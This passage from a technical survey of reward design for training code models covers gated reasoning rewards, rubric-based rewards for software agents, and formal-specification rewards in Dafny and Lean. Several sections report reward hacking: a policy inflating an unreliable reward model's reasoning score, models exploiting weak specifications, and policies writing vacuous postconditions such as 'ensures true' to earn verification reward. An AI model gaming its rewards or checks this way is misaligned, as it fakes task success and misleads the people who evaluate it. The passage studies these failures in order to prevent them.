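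All four differences favour SRaR, but they come from the same two trained models, so one lucky training run could have produced all of them. SRaR averaged only 0.36 points more than DAPO, which trains on tests alone, while RaR averaged 0.61 points less. On these figures, adding a rubric score for the whole response made the policy slightly worse, and most of the improvement from assigning credit to steps instead came from recovering that loss.

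### Rewarding reasoning only when the program works

ReCode also rewards reasoning, but uses one score per response. Fan and colleagues first looked at how often working programs come with sound reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote 50 solutions to each of several hundred programming problems, and GPT-4o-mini judged the reasoning. They excluded solutions whose code did not follow the stated reasoning from the count.

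| Reasoning | Programs that passed | Programs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3,133 | 8,376 |
| Flawed | 5,051 | 16,586 |

Of the programs that passed, 62% came with flawed reasoning, compared with 66% of those that failed, so a test-based reward would often strengthen reasoning that the judge considers flawed. Programs with flawless reasoning passed only 27% of the time, and those with flawed reasoning 23%. Fan and colleagues call this link between reasoning and correctness strong because it is highly statistically significant, but with more than 33,000 programs, even a weak link is significant.

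Fan and colleagues built a reward model to score reasoning during training. A large model wrote a reasoning process for each problem, then an improved version and a version with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a missing step. The reward model learned from pairs of these versions to give the better one a higher score.

Natural flaws were much harder to recognise than these examples might suggest. On 219 human-checked pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the sound reasoning 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4-Turbo did about as well, at 63.7%.

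A policy could easily exploit such an unreliable model, so ReCode uses its score only if the program passes every test:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{tests}} = 1]\, R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

The first two terms are 0 or 1, and the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the program passes and 0 otherwise. The specification reward for the vulnerability detector has a similar gate, because location and reasoning count only if the type is right.

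Suppose four programs have the right format. The table shows their rewards with this condition and with a plain sum of the three terms.

| Program | Reasoning score | Reward, gated | Advantage | Reward, plain sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.8 | 2.8 | +1.35 | 2.8 | +1.31 |
| Passes | 0.2 | 2.2 | +0.58 | 2.2 | +0.33 |
| Fails | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.96 | 1.9 | −0.16 |
| Fails | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.96 | 1.1 | −1.47 |

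With the plain sum, the failing program with well-written reasoning gets almost no penalty. The effect is worse on hard problems, where all four programs may fail. The reward model's scores alone then determine which response GRPO strengthens, whereas the gated reward gives all four the same score, so GRPO learns nothing from the group.

### What happens without the gate

Fan and colleagues tested the plain sum on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Within 50 training steps, the average reasoning score rose almost to its maximum of 1, while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. The policy had learned to get higher scores from the reward model without writing better programs. With the gate, the reasoning score rose slowly and performance improved along with it.

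A softer condition, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict one over the comparison's 500 steps. One likely reason is that a program with an unworkable method can pass most tests, as in the grid problem, and still keep most of its reasoning reward.

The full runs lasted 1,600 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, and the average covers all nine scores that Fan and colleagues report.

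| Training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 71.7 | 41.0 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, tests and format | 81.1 | 75.1 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| ReCode | 86.0 | 76.2 | 54.0 | 58.5 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise a relative gain of 16.1% over the untrained model, but much of it came from ordinary GRPO, and the reasoning reward added 3.6 points. The LiveCodeBench percentages fit a test set of 166 problems, of which ReCode solved 46 and GRPO 39. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the same reward model, ReCode solved six more of these problems than GRPO. It also raised the average on three mathematics benchmarks from 48.0% to 51.5%. They report no repeated runs, but the gains recur across models and tasks, so chance is a less likely explanation than it is for SRaR's results on code.

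The gate protects the policy only when programs fail. When every program in a group passes, the advantages again depend entirely on the reasoning score, and GRPO can magnify a difference of 0.02 in that score, as it does with small differences in pass rate. Fan and colleagues see a benefit in such groups still contributing to training, but the reward model misjudges more than a third of difficult pairs, so the reasoning it prefers may be no better.

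The gate also discards correct reasoning when the code contains a small mistake. Fan and colleagues describe programs that failed only because of a missing import. SRaR would still credit the sound steps in such a response, but it could also reward steps that merely satisfy the judge. Testing a version of SRaR that applied the rubric only to passing programs would show which problem matters more on code, but neither team did this.

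## The cost of a specification for every training example

SRaR needed a rubric for each of 16,560 mathematics problems, and the specification reward for the vulnerability detector needed a specification for each of 15,594 functions. Language models wrote the rubrics and specifications because writing so many by hand would take too long. The specification reward improved the detector only slightly more than a root-cause reward that needed no specifications, so whether specifications are worthwhile depends largely on what they cost to produce.

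### From a patch to a specification

Li and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write each specification from the function and its context, the CVE description, the commit message, the patch, and a note on whether the code is vulnerable or repaired. The model filled in a template with three checks, on the verdict, the evidence and the mechanism.

Repaired code has a separate template. For the Intel driver function, the two templates might produce these checks:

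| Check | Vulnerable version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Reports a NULL pointer dereference | Reports no flaw, or only flaws of other types |
| Evidence | Cites `pdata->name = devm_kasprintf(...)` as the source of the problem | Cites `if (!pdata->name) return -ENOMEM;` as the safeguard |
| Mechanism | Explains that the allocation can return NULL and that the code never checks the result | Explains that the function now stops if the allocation fails |

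The reference data do not fully determine some of these entries. Because this patch removed no code, the table uses the allocation line as the evidence. The judge gives full credit for the mechanism only if the analysis explains both the cause and the consequence. The reference texts do not give the line where the kernel would use the missing name, so the model has to describe the consequence in general terms or guess the line.

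During training, the judge receives only the specification and the policy's analysis, without the patch and CVE description that the root-cause judge receives for every response. This shortens the input but removes a safeguard. A mistake in a specification affects the scoring of every response to that function, each time the function comes up in training, whereas a root-cause judge that misinterprets a patch may score only one response incorrectly.

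### Which costs the specification adds

Much of the cost of a specification reward comes from using a judge, and the root-cause reward shares that cost. The table separates the judge's cost from the rest, assuming eight rollouts per function because Li and colleagues do not report the number they used.

| Cost | Label reward | Root-cause reward | Specification reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | Labels | Labels, CVE descriptions, commit messages, patches | Same as root cause |
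| Human design | A fixed rule | Two sets of judge instructions | Two writing templates, two sets of judge instructions, three weights |
| Specifications to write | 0 | 0 | 15,594 |
| Judgements per pass through the data | 0 | 124,752 | 124,752 |
| What needs checking | Labels | Labels and judge | Labels, judge and specifications |

In the first pass, writing the specifications adds one model call for every eight judgements. Later passes reuse the same specifications. With *G* rollouts per function and *E* passes, the number of extra calls relative to the number of judgements is

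$$\frac{N}{N \cdot G \cdot E} = \frac{1}{GE}$$

where *N* is the number of training functions. With eight rollouts, the extra calls amount to 12.5% after one pass and 2.5% after five.

GRPO training took about 384 GPU-hours, or 48 hours on eight GPUs. If writing a specification and judging a response each took 10 GPU-seconds, a figure chosen only for illustration, writing all the specifications would take about 43 GPU-hours, or 11% of the reported training time. One pass of judging would take about 347 GPU-hours, or 90%. Li and colleagues call the overhead of generating specifications "significant", but under these assumptions judging would take eight times as much compute. The real ratio depends on the length of each call. To write a specification, the model reads about 2,000 tokens of code and context on average, while the judge reads an analysis and a short list of checks.

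The human work is harder to estimate. Li and colleagues chose the weights for type, location and reasoning because many responses identified the right type but not the relevant code, and some identified the code but explained the flaw wrongly. They did not compare other weights. A developer who wanted specifications for another kind of bug or another language might have to revise both the templates and the weights.

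Checking the specifications could take more human time than anything else. At two minutes each, reviewing all 15,594 would take about 520 hours. Reviewing a random sample of 400 would take about 13 hours, but even if the reviewers found no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit would be about 120 faulty specifications in the full set. Li and colleagues report manually checking the judge and the extracted code context, but not the specifications.

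The reference data take little work to assemble only because other people have already written descriptions and patches for public vulnerabilities. Even so, Li and colleagues had to remove duplicates and extract the relevant context for each function, partly by compiling the projects. A company that wanted to train on its own security fixes might have patches but no descriptions, and would have to write the descriptions or train without them.

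Li and colleagues did not measure the overhead of specifications, and they kept the root-cause reward as their default.

### Rubrics that require reading a repository

A vulnerability specification takes one model call because the model receives the answer along with the code. Rubrics for software agents take more calls when the model that writes them has to work out what a good repair would involve. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the rubrics. The agent receives a bug description and has up to 30 turns to search the repository, read files and run commands, but it cannot see the developers' repair or the hidden tests.

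The agent then writes criteria under four headings: the scope of the edit, agreement with the bug description, avoidance of cheating or collateral damage, and expected behaviour when the code runs. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 judges whether a patch meets each one, and the patch's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

Exploring the repository makes the criteria more specific. For one bug, a model given only the description wrote a criterion requiring a change to the file "that contains HTML generation logic". The agent searched the code, and its criterion named the `KeyboardTransform` class in `transforms.py`. A judge that sees only the patch can check the agent's criterion much more easily.

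Raghavendra and colleagues used the rubrics only to choose among finished patches. Two models each wrote 16 patches for every bug in SWE-bench Verified, and each method selected one. The table gives the percentage of bugs that the selected patch repaired and the average cost per bug, which covers preparing a rubric, tests or a model patch and then scoring all 16 candidates.

| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Cost per bug |
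|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.6 | 39.6 | – |
| Model rates each patch directly | 37.1 | 50.2 | – |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 | $0.52 |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0 | 49.6 | $0.74 |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6 | 54.2 | $0.29 |
| Perfect selection | 51.4 | 65.6 | – |

The cost figure for the similarity method comes from a run that gave the agent 50 turns, which raised its score on Qwen3-32B's patches to 36.6%. Rubrics were still cheaper and more accurate, closing about 60% of the gap between random and perfect selection. Their lead over direct rating is 3.5 to 4 points, or about 20 bugs out of 500, so its size is uncertain.

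Much of that lead depended on the exploration. When the same model wrote rubrics from the bug description alone, the result fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. For Qwen3-32B, rubrics then did slightly worse than direct rating, which needs no rubric.

Using a cheaper model to write the rubrics also loses much of the benefit. With rubrics written by Qwen3-32B, selection among Qwen3-Coder's patches succeeded on about 43% of the bugs, compared with 39.6% for random choice, partly because Qwen3-32B produced a usable rubric file for only 74.6% of the bugs. Raghavendra and colleagues improved its rubrics by fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples of Claude's work, so a developer can pay for an expensive model on part of the data and train a cheaper one to write rubrics for the rest.

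### The price and stability of a rubric

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same method to evaluate patches, also without training a policy. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one rubric for each of the 500 bugs, with a median of 10 criteria per rubric, and GPT-5.4 scored 7,291 patches from 15 systems.

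Accuracy here means how often the rubric scores a patch that passes the tests above a patch for the same bug that fails, counting ties as half. It averaged 82.6% but varied widely between bugs. Among bugs that had both kinds of patch, the rubric ordered every such pair correctly on 27%, but did no better than chance on 9%.

A rubric cost $0.25 at the median and a judgement $0.0052, so writing one rubric cost as much as about 48 judgements. With eight rollouts per task, judging would take about six passes through the data to cost as much as writing the rubrics. For 60,000 training tasks, rubrics at the average price of $0.28 would cost about $16,800, while judging eight rollouts for each task would cost about $2,500 per pass. For vulnerability specifications, by contrast, writing takes one call and judging probably accounts for most of the cost.

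These prices depend on the settings. The provider charges less for text it has processed recently, and without this discount the median rubric would have cost $1.16. Gerek and colleagues also tried a judge that reasoned before answering. It used about ten times as many output tokens and gave less consistent scores. They did not establish which setting was more accurate.

The "execution-free" rubrics also relied on test results at one stage, when Gerek and colleagues refined the instructions for writing them with an automated search that used 809 patches with known results. On bugs outside that search, the rubrics ordered 83.8% of pairs correctly, so the overall figure does not seem to come from tuning on the evaluation data. But a team with no tests could not repeat the search on its own code.

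To measure stability, they took 100 bugs and had the judge score the same patches five times with the same rubric. They then had the agent write three independent rubrics for each bug.

| | Same rubric, new judgement | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation of a patch's score | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Bugs on which four patches kept the same order | 63 of 100 | 33 to 37 of 100 |

A patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average when the agent wrote a new rubric. A shift that affected every patch in a group equally would not change the GRPO advantages, but a change in the patches' order can turn a reward for one patch into a penalty. The overall ability to separate passing from failing patches varied much less, from 81.8% to 84.2% across the three sets, so most of the instability affects individual bugs.

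Even with a fixed rubric, a judge can make large errors on individual patches. One bug in the Django web framework required a new default value for a setting, and four systems submitted the same one-line repair. The judge gave three of the patches 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. If these four patches formed a GRPO group, three would get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth −1.73. GRPO would then push the probability of the same edit both up and down in a single update.

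### Rubrics in the reward for a software agent

Of the three projects with software agents, only *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses its rubrics to train a policy. The team built about 140,000 practice bugs in 77 repositories and kept 60,000. For each training task, a model wrote a rubric that could include the files or functions the agent should examine, the kind of edit it should make, and a reasonable number of steps. The rubric could also penalise habits such as running the same tests repeatedly without changing the code.

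Han and colleagues describe this as feedback on intermediate steps, but during training the reward applies to the whole attempt. A separate scoring model reads the completed sequence of actions and gives it one score *s* between 0 and 1. The reward then combines *s* with the test result:

$$R = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests fail} \\ \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests pass} \end{cases}$$

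The constant $\gamma$ lies between 0.5 and 1. If it is 0.8, failing attempts earn at most 0.2 and passing attempts at least 0.8. SWE-TRACE judges the steps but gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. It scores individual actions only after training, when the policy proposes several next actions and the scoring model helps choose which to execute.

The reward prevents a good rubric score from lifting a failing attempt above a passing one, but it does not limit the rubric's influence when every attempt fails. Suppose four failing attempts have rubric scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. With $\gamma$ at 0.8, their rewards are 0.18, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and GRPO's normalization turns this small difference into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Any other permitted value of $\gamma$ would give the same advantages. ReCode, which rewards reasoning only when the program works, would get no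 training signal from such a group. SWE-TRACE does get one, but it comes entirely from the rubric.

Han and colleagues report that the whole pipeline substantially improved models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified. The pipeline also includes new training data and the guided choice of actions after training, so the rubric reward accounts for at most part of the improvement.

Unlike Agentic Rubrics, SWE-TRACE still needs working environments and tests for every repository, and only 77 of more than 1,000 candidates met its requirements. Writing rubrics and judging attempts against them adds to this work. To reduce the added work, Han and colleagues trained one model to write rubrics and another to score attempts. The scoring model learned from pairs of attempts where one passed the tests and the other failed, or where a larger model using the rubric preferred one.

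### When a specification is wrong or too narrow

A specification can be wrong because its writer misunderstood the code, or too narrow because it accepts only one of several valid answers. The Intel driver shows how both errors would affect training. Suppose the policy writes four responses about the vulnerable version:

- **A** reports a NULL pointer dereference caused by the unchecked result of `devm_kasprintf`.
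- **B** identifies the same missing check and its consequence, but classifies the flaw as an unchecked return value.
- **C** reports a NULL pointer dereference and falsely blames `devm_kcalloc`.
- **D** calls the code safe.

A sound specification accepts both names for the flaw. A narrow one accepts only "NULL pointer dereference". A wrong one accepts both names but gives `devm_kcalloc` as the faulty call. If the judge applies each specification literally, the rewards and advantages are:

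| Response | Sound: reward | Advantage | Narrow: reward | Advantage | Wrong: reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 1 | +0.87 | 1 | +1.44 | 0.4 | +0.10 |
| B (true) | 1 | +0.87 | −0.4 | −0.93 | 0.4 | +0.10 |
| C (false) | 0.4 | −0.17 | 0.4 | +0.42 | 1 | +1.31 |
| D (false) | −0.4 | −1.57 | −0.4 | −0.93 | −0.4 | −1.51 |

Under the narrow specification, response B gets the same penalty as the response that missed the flaw, because evidence and reasoning count only if the type is right. The false claim in C gets a positive advantage. Under the wrong specification, C gets about 13 times the credit of either true response. A better judge would not help, because it would apply the specification correctly.

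The judge can avoid the narrow reading, because its instructions are to check whether the reported type "semantically matches" the known one. How often it avoids that reading is unknown. The root-cause reward should accept both A and B, since its judge does not require a particular name for the flaw.

The evidence of narrow criteria is stronger for software agents. Gerek and colleagues told their agent to write criteria that any correct repair could meet. They then measured how closely the added code in patches that passed the tests resembled the developers' own. Similar patches averaged 0.87 on the criteria, while dissimilar ones averaged 0.78. The gap was widest for criteria about which code to change. Some of the gap may reflect differences in quality that the tests missed, but it is what one would expect if some criteria described a particular repair instead of the problem.

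Such a gap could reduce the variety of repairs a policy produces during training. When every attempt in a group passes the tests, a reward like SWE-TRACE's depends entirely on the rubric, so a rubric that even slightly favors one style of repair could make the policy less likely to produce equally good alternatives.

Even the developers' own repairs met every criterion for only 59 of the 500 bugs, and scored below 0.5 for 47. The cause could be an unnecessary criterion, a judging error or a real shortcoming in the repair. To study similar disagreements, Raghavendra and colleagues took passing patches that scored below 0.7 overall and had GPT-5 classify the criteria they had failed. It rated 54% of these failures useful, for example because the patch had missed the underlying cause, and 46% unhelpful, often because the criterion was too specific or redundant. GPT-5 had also judged the patches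 originally, so this was not an independent check.

Rubrics can also leave out something essential. One patch for the Astropy library met nearly all its criteria and scored 0.94, but a stray line prevented Python from loading the file. The criteria covered the requested behaviour and the existing interface, but none required the file to be valid Python. An ordinary syntax checker would have caught the error with almost no extra work. SWE-TRACE's reward also uses test results, so it would have placed this patch below every patch that passed.

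Human review could remove some bad criteria before training. Gerek and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues in which a judge agreed more with human raters when it used a rubric that developers had revised than when it used an unedited one. The raters had used the revised rubric themselves, which would have raised agreement even if the revisions had not made the rubric more accurate. Review is also better at finding unnecessary criteria than missing ones. Gerek and colleagues suggest that experts look for missing criteria by listing a task's requirements independently of the rubric, but this would mean doing by hand much of the work that the model was meant to save.

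## Formal specifications as rewards

The specifications in the previous section were in English, so a judge had to interpret them. A formal specification states in logic what a program must do. Without a judge, a tool called a verifier can check the program against the specification by constructing mathematical proofs.

### A function that returns the largest element

This function is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It follows an example in *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to write specifications.

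```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> m >= a[k]
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which the caller must meet. Here the array must have at least one element. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which the function guarantees if the precondition is met. In this case, the result `m` is at least as large as every element.

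The verifier can't run the loop on every possible array, so it uses loop invariants, statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. The important invariant here is that `m` is at least as large as each of the first `i` elements. Dafny proves that it is true at the start and that each pass keeps it true. When the loop ends, `i` equals the array's length, so the postcondition follows.

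Yet this postcondition admits wrong programs. If a programmer adds `m := m + 1` after the loop, the function returns 6 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and Dafny still accepts it. The specification also has to say that the result is an element of the array:

```dafny
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && m == a[k]
```

Together, the two postconditions leave 5 as the only possible answer. This stronger specification takes more proof, because the programmer needs another invariant for the new postcondition, that `m` is one of the first `i` elements.

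### The verifier's verdict as a reward

A trainer can give a program a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. Acceptance means that the program meets the specification on every input the precondition allows, whereas tests cover only the inputs that someone chose. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) points out that the verifier never accepts a false claim but sometimes fails to prove a true one. A correct program can therefore receive a reward of 0.

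The verdict does not show whether the specification expresses what its author meant. If the specification had only the first postcondition, the version of `Max` that adds 1 would earn the full reward. Wrong programs can earn reward under a weak specification, as they can under weak unit tests.

In the master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models with GRPO to write Dafny programs for given specifications. The reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the problems. For example, if a postcondition requires only a non-negative result, a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. Tan then removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the models revise their programs after seeing the verifier's messages. The share of verified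 programs then rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because both the tasks and the method changed, the two final figures don't show how much of the original gain came from exploiting weak specifications.

### When the policy writes the specification

If the policy also writes the specification, it can earn the reward without describing the program. Every program satisfies the postcondition `ensures true`. The precondition `requires false` allows no inputs, so the verifier has nothing to prove. Banning these exact phrases would not be enough, because Yan and colleagues found their models writing postconditions such as `11 > 10` and `"abc" == "abc"`.

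Re:Form trains Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add specifications to existing Dafny code. Its dataset has about 20,000 programs, most of them translated from Python. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications and the verifier checked them, so nobody had to annotate individual programs. Re:Form uses 3,000 examples for SFT and 4,500 for GRPO, with four rollouts per program.

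The policy gets a syntax reward if its output compiles and a verification reward if the verifier proves that the code meets the specification. A third reward, the subset reward, depends on whether the specification is at least as strong as Claude's. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the reference precondition and postcondition, and $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ the policy's. The verifier must prove both

$$P \Rightarrow \hat P \qquad\text{and}\qquad P \Rightarrow (\hat Q \Rightarrow Q)$$

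The policy's precondition must allow every input that the reference allows, which rules out `requires false`. On those inputs, the policy's postcondition must exclude every output that the reference excludes. Suppose the reference for `Max` requires the result to be at least every element and to be an element itself. A policy that writes only the first condition fails, because 6 satisfies it for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] but is not an element. If Claude's reference contains only the first condition, a policy that writes both still passes, so the policy can improve on the reference.

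On their own, these formulas would also accept `ensures false`, because a false statement implies everything. The verification reward rules this out, since no program that finishes can satisfy `false`. A variant trained without this reward still produced more verified specifications than the SFT model, so the policy did not exploit the weakness on a large scale.

The table gives results for 512 held-out programs. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that every specification counted as strong also passed the verifier.

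| Model and training | Verified (%) | At least as strong as reference (%) | Strong share of verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, SFT | 33.6 | 18.0 | 54 |
| 0.5B, syntax and verification rewards | 92.8 | 20.7 | 22 |
| 0.5B, subset reward added | 65.8 | 30.1 | 46 |
| 14B, SFT | 62.9 | 34.2 | 54 |
| 14B, syntax and verification rewards | 92.6 | 37.3 | 40 |
| 14B, subset reward added | 85.9 | 55.3 | 64 |

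Training without the subset reward raised the 14B model's share of verified specifications by about 30 points, but its share of strong ones by only 3. According to Yan and colleagues, the model had learned to leave out clauses it could not prove. Adding the subset reward lowered the share of verified specifications by 6.7 points and raised the share of strong ones by 18 points. As with the root-cause reward for the vulnerability detector, changing what a yes-or-no reward measured produced a large gain.

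The models did much worse on DafnyComp, a benchmark of programs that combine several functions. The 14B model's verified share there was 14.0% after reinforcement learning and 8.3% after SFT. Claude, which had written the training specifications, scored 2.7%.

### Counting the wrong outputs that a specification rejects

The subset reward stops rising once the policy matches the reference, even if the reference is weak. *SpecRL* illustrates this with a function that searches a list for a name. The reference specification requires the name to be in the list if the function returns "found". It sets no condition for "not found", so a function that always returns "not found" would pass.

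Huang, Zhang and colleagues therefore test specifications against wrong outputs. They run the function on inputs proposed by a language model, have the model alter the outputs, and count how many the specification rejects. In the search example, the reference specification rejected 2 of 8. A specification learned with a Re:Form-style reward rejected 5, because it covered only the first item in the list. The specification learned with SpecRL rejected all 8.

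SpecRL gives 0.2 points for code that compiles and another 0.3 if it verifies. Verified specifications earn up to 0.5 more, in proportion to the wrong outputs they reject. On programs from DafnyComp, specifications from the 7B model trained this way rejected 24.3% of the wrong outputs, compared with 17.6% for the Re:Form-style reward. They also matched or exceeded the reference more often (5.9% compared with 3.0%), although only the Re:Form-style reward trained the model to do that. These scores come from one training run per model size and reward, but SpecRL rejected more wrong outputs at all four sizes.

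A graded reward helped here, unlike the pass rate in code generation, probably because a verified specification is already true of the code. Each additional wrong output it rejects brings it closer to an exact description. This depends on requiring verification first. In a 1.5B run without the verification reward, the share of rejected outputs rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer specifications verified than after SFT.

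SpecRL defines a wrong output as one that the existing code would not produce. If the code has a bug, the highest-scoring specification describes the buggy behavior. For example, the highest-scoring specification for the vulnerable Intel driver function would allow the function to succeed without storing a name.

### Writing specifications from a description

To find such a bug, someone has to derive the specification from what the program is supposed to do. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measures this skill on 189 tasks in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The model reads a description in English and writes a precondition and postcondition. The evaluator first tries to prove them equivalent to a human-checked reference. If it can't, it tests whether they accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones.

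OpenAI's o3 did best in the original results, getting 72.6% of its programs, 52.3% of its specifications and 4.9% of its proofs correct. Newer models have made some of these figures obsolete, but the tests were also too lenient. *VeriScale* (2026) expanded VERINA's test suites, and GPT-5.5's specification score fell by 24.34% relative to its original score, while its code score fell by 10.59%. If the added tests are sound, about a quarter of the specifications that had passed were faulty.

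*VeriContest* (2026) finds a similar ranking of skills on competitive programming problems. On a 300-problem version, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from the description for 97% of the problems and correct specifications for 57%. It proved that the code it was given was correct for 14.67% and completed the whole sequence for 6.33%.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) shows that many of the faulty specifications for Verus, a Rust verifier, are too weak. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted the right answers for 77% of the problems, but only 58% also rejected the wrong ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 82% and 78%. The benchmark's language-model judges overlooked errors that the tests caught, so replacing the tests with a judge would bring back the problem that formal specifications were meant to avoid.

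### What the seL4 proof cost

The best-documented human costs come from seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its C code meets a formal specification. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the blog of Gernot Heiser, one of those developers, gives these sizes:

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Code | 8,500 |
| Specification | 4,900 |
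| Hand-written proof | 165,000 |

Each line of specification required about 34 lines of proof. The verification took 11 person-years; the usual figure of 20 includes the reusable tools and libraries. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and implementation.

A more complete specification requires a disproportionately longer proof. The blog post cites a finding that proof length grows with the square of statement length, so a specification twice as long would need a proof about four times as long. The post also shows how easily a short specification can omit a requirement. Suppose a sorting function must return a list of the same length as its input, in ascending order, containing only numbers from the input. For [1, 0, 1], the wrong answer [0, 0, 1] meets all these conditions, so the specification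 must also require each number to occur as often as it does in the input.

Even simple programs take people hours to specify. Yan and colleagues cite a project in which two computer scientists needed about 220 hours for 50 entry-level programs. At that rate, the 4,500 programs in Re:Form's GRPO training would have taken about 20,000 hours, or ten person-years.

Language models have made this kind of annotation much cheaper. Huang, Zhang and colleagues spent about $250 on wrong-output tests for 5,002 programs, or 5 cents per program, although training four models also took 3,160 GPU-hours. Models can also do more of the proving when they work in several steps. On a small set of Lean tasks, Tan raised the success rate from 46.2% to 69.2% by having a model divide proofs into parts and revise them using the verifier's messages. But the results were still weak on tasks from a real cryptography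 library, and none of these experiments approaches the scale of seL4.

Making proofs easier to produce saves human work because the verifier checks them regardless of who wrote them. But a person still has to decide whether a specification expresses the intended behaviour. Coding agents also leave much of that behaviour out of the specifications they write. In *VeriBench*, which asks agents to formalise and prove properties of code in Lean, none of three agents covered more than 11% of the reference theorems. Specifications could become most of the human work in future projects, even though they made up a small part of seL4's text.

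### Why security is harder to specify

A functional specification defines the correct output for each input. A security specification must also rule out anything an attacker could exploit, including effects the functional specification does not cover.

A reward based on a postcondition can give full marks to insecure code. For a function that compares a guess with a stored password, the postcondition requires the result to be true exactly when the two are equal, so each input has one correct output. A function that stops at the first wrong character meets this postcondition, but it runs slightly longer when more of the first characters are right. An attacker who can measure the time can therefore guess the password one character at a time.

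Confidentiality is also harder to express because it compares two runs of a program, while an ordinary postcondition describes one. Let $O(x, s)$ be everything an attacker can observe when the program runs with public input $x$ and secret $s$. If the program reveals nothing about the secret, then for all $x$, $s_1$ and $s_2$

$$O(x, s_1) = O(x, s_2)$$

This rule is too strict for the password function, which has to reveal whether the guess was right. Someone must decide which information may leak and what an attacker can observe, and the verifier can't check those decisions. The seL4 developers also had to go beyond functional correctness, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe separate proofs for access control and information flow in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

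Some memory errors are easier to specify because one rule, such as "never use a NULL pointer", applies to every program. But a verifier applying this rule would miss the flaw in the Intel driver if it checked only the function itself, which never uses the missing name. To catch it, the verifier would need a postcondition that the name is not NULL whenever the function succeeds. Without that postcondition, a verifier-based reward would give the vulnerable and repaired versions the same score.
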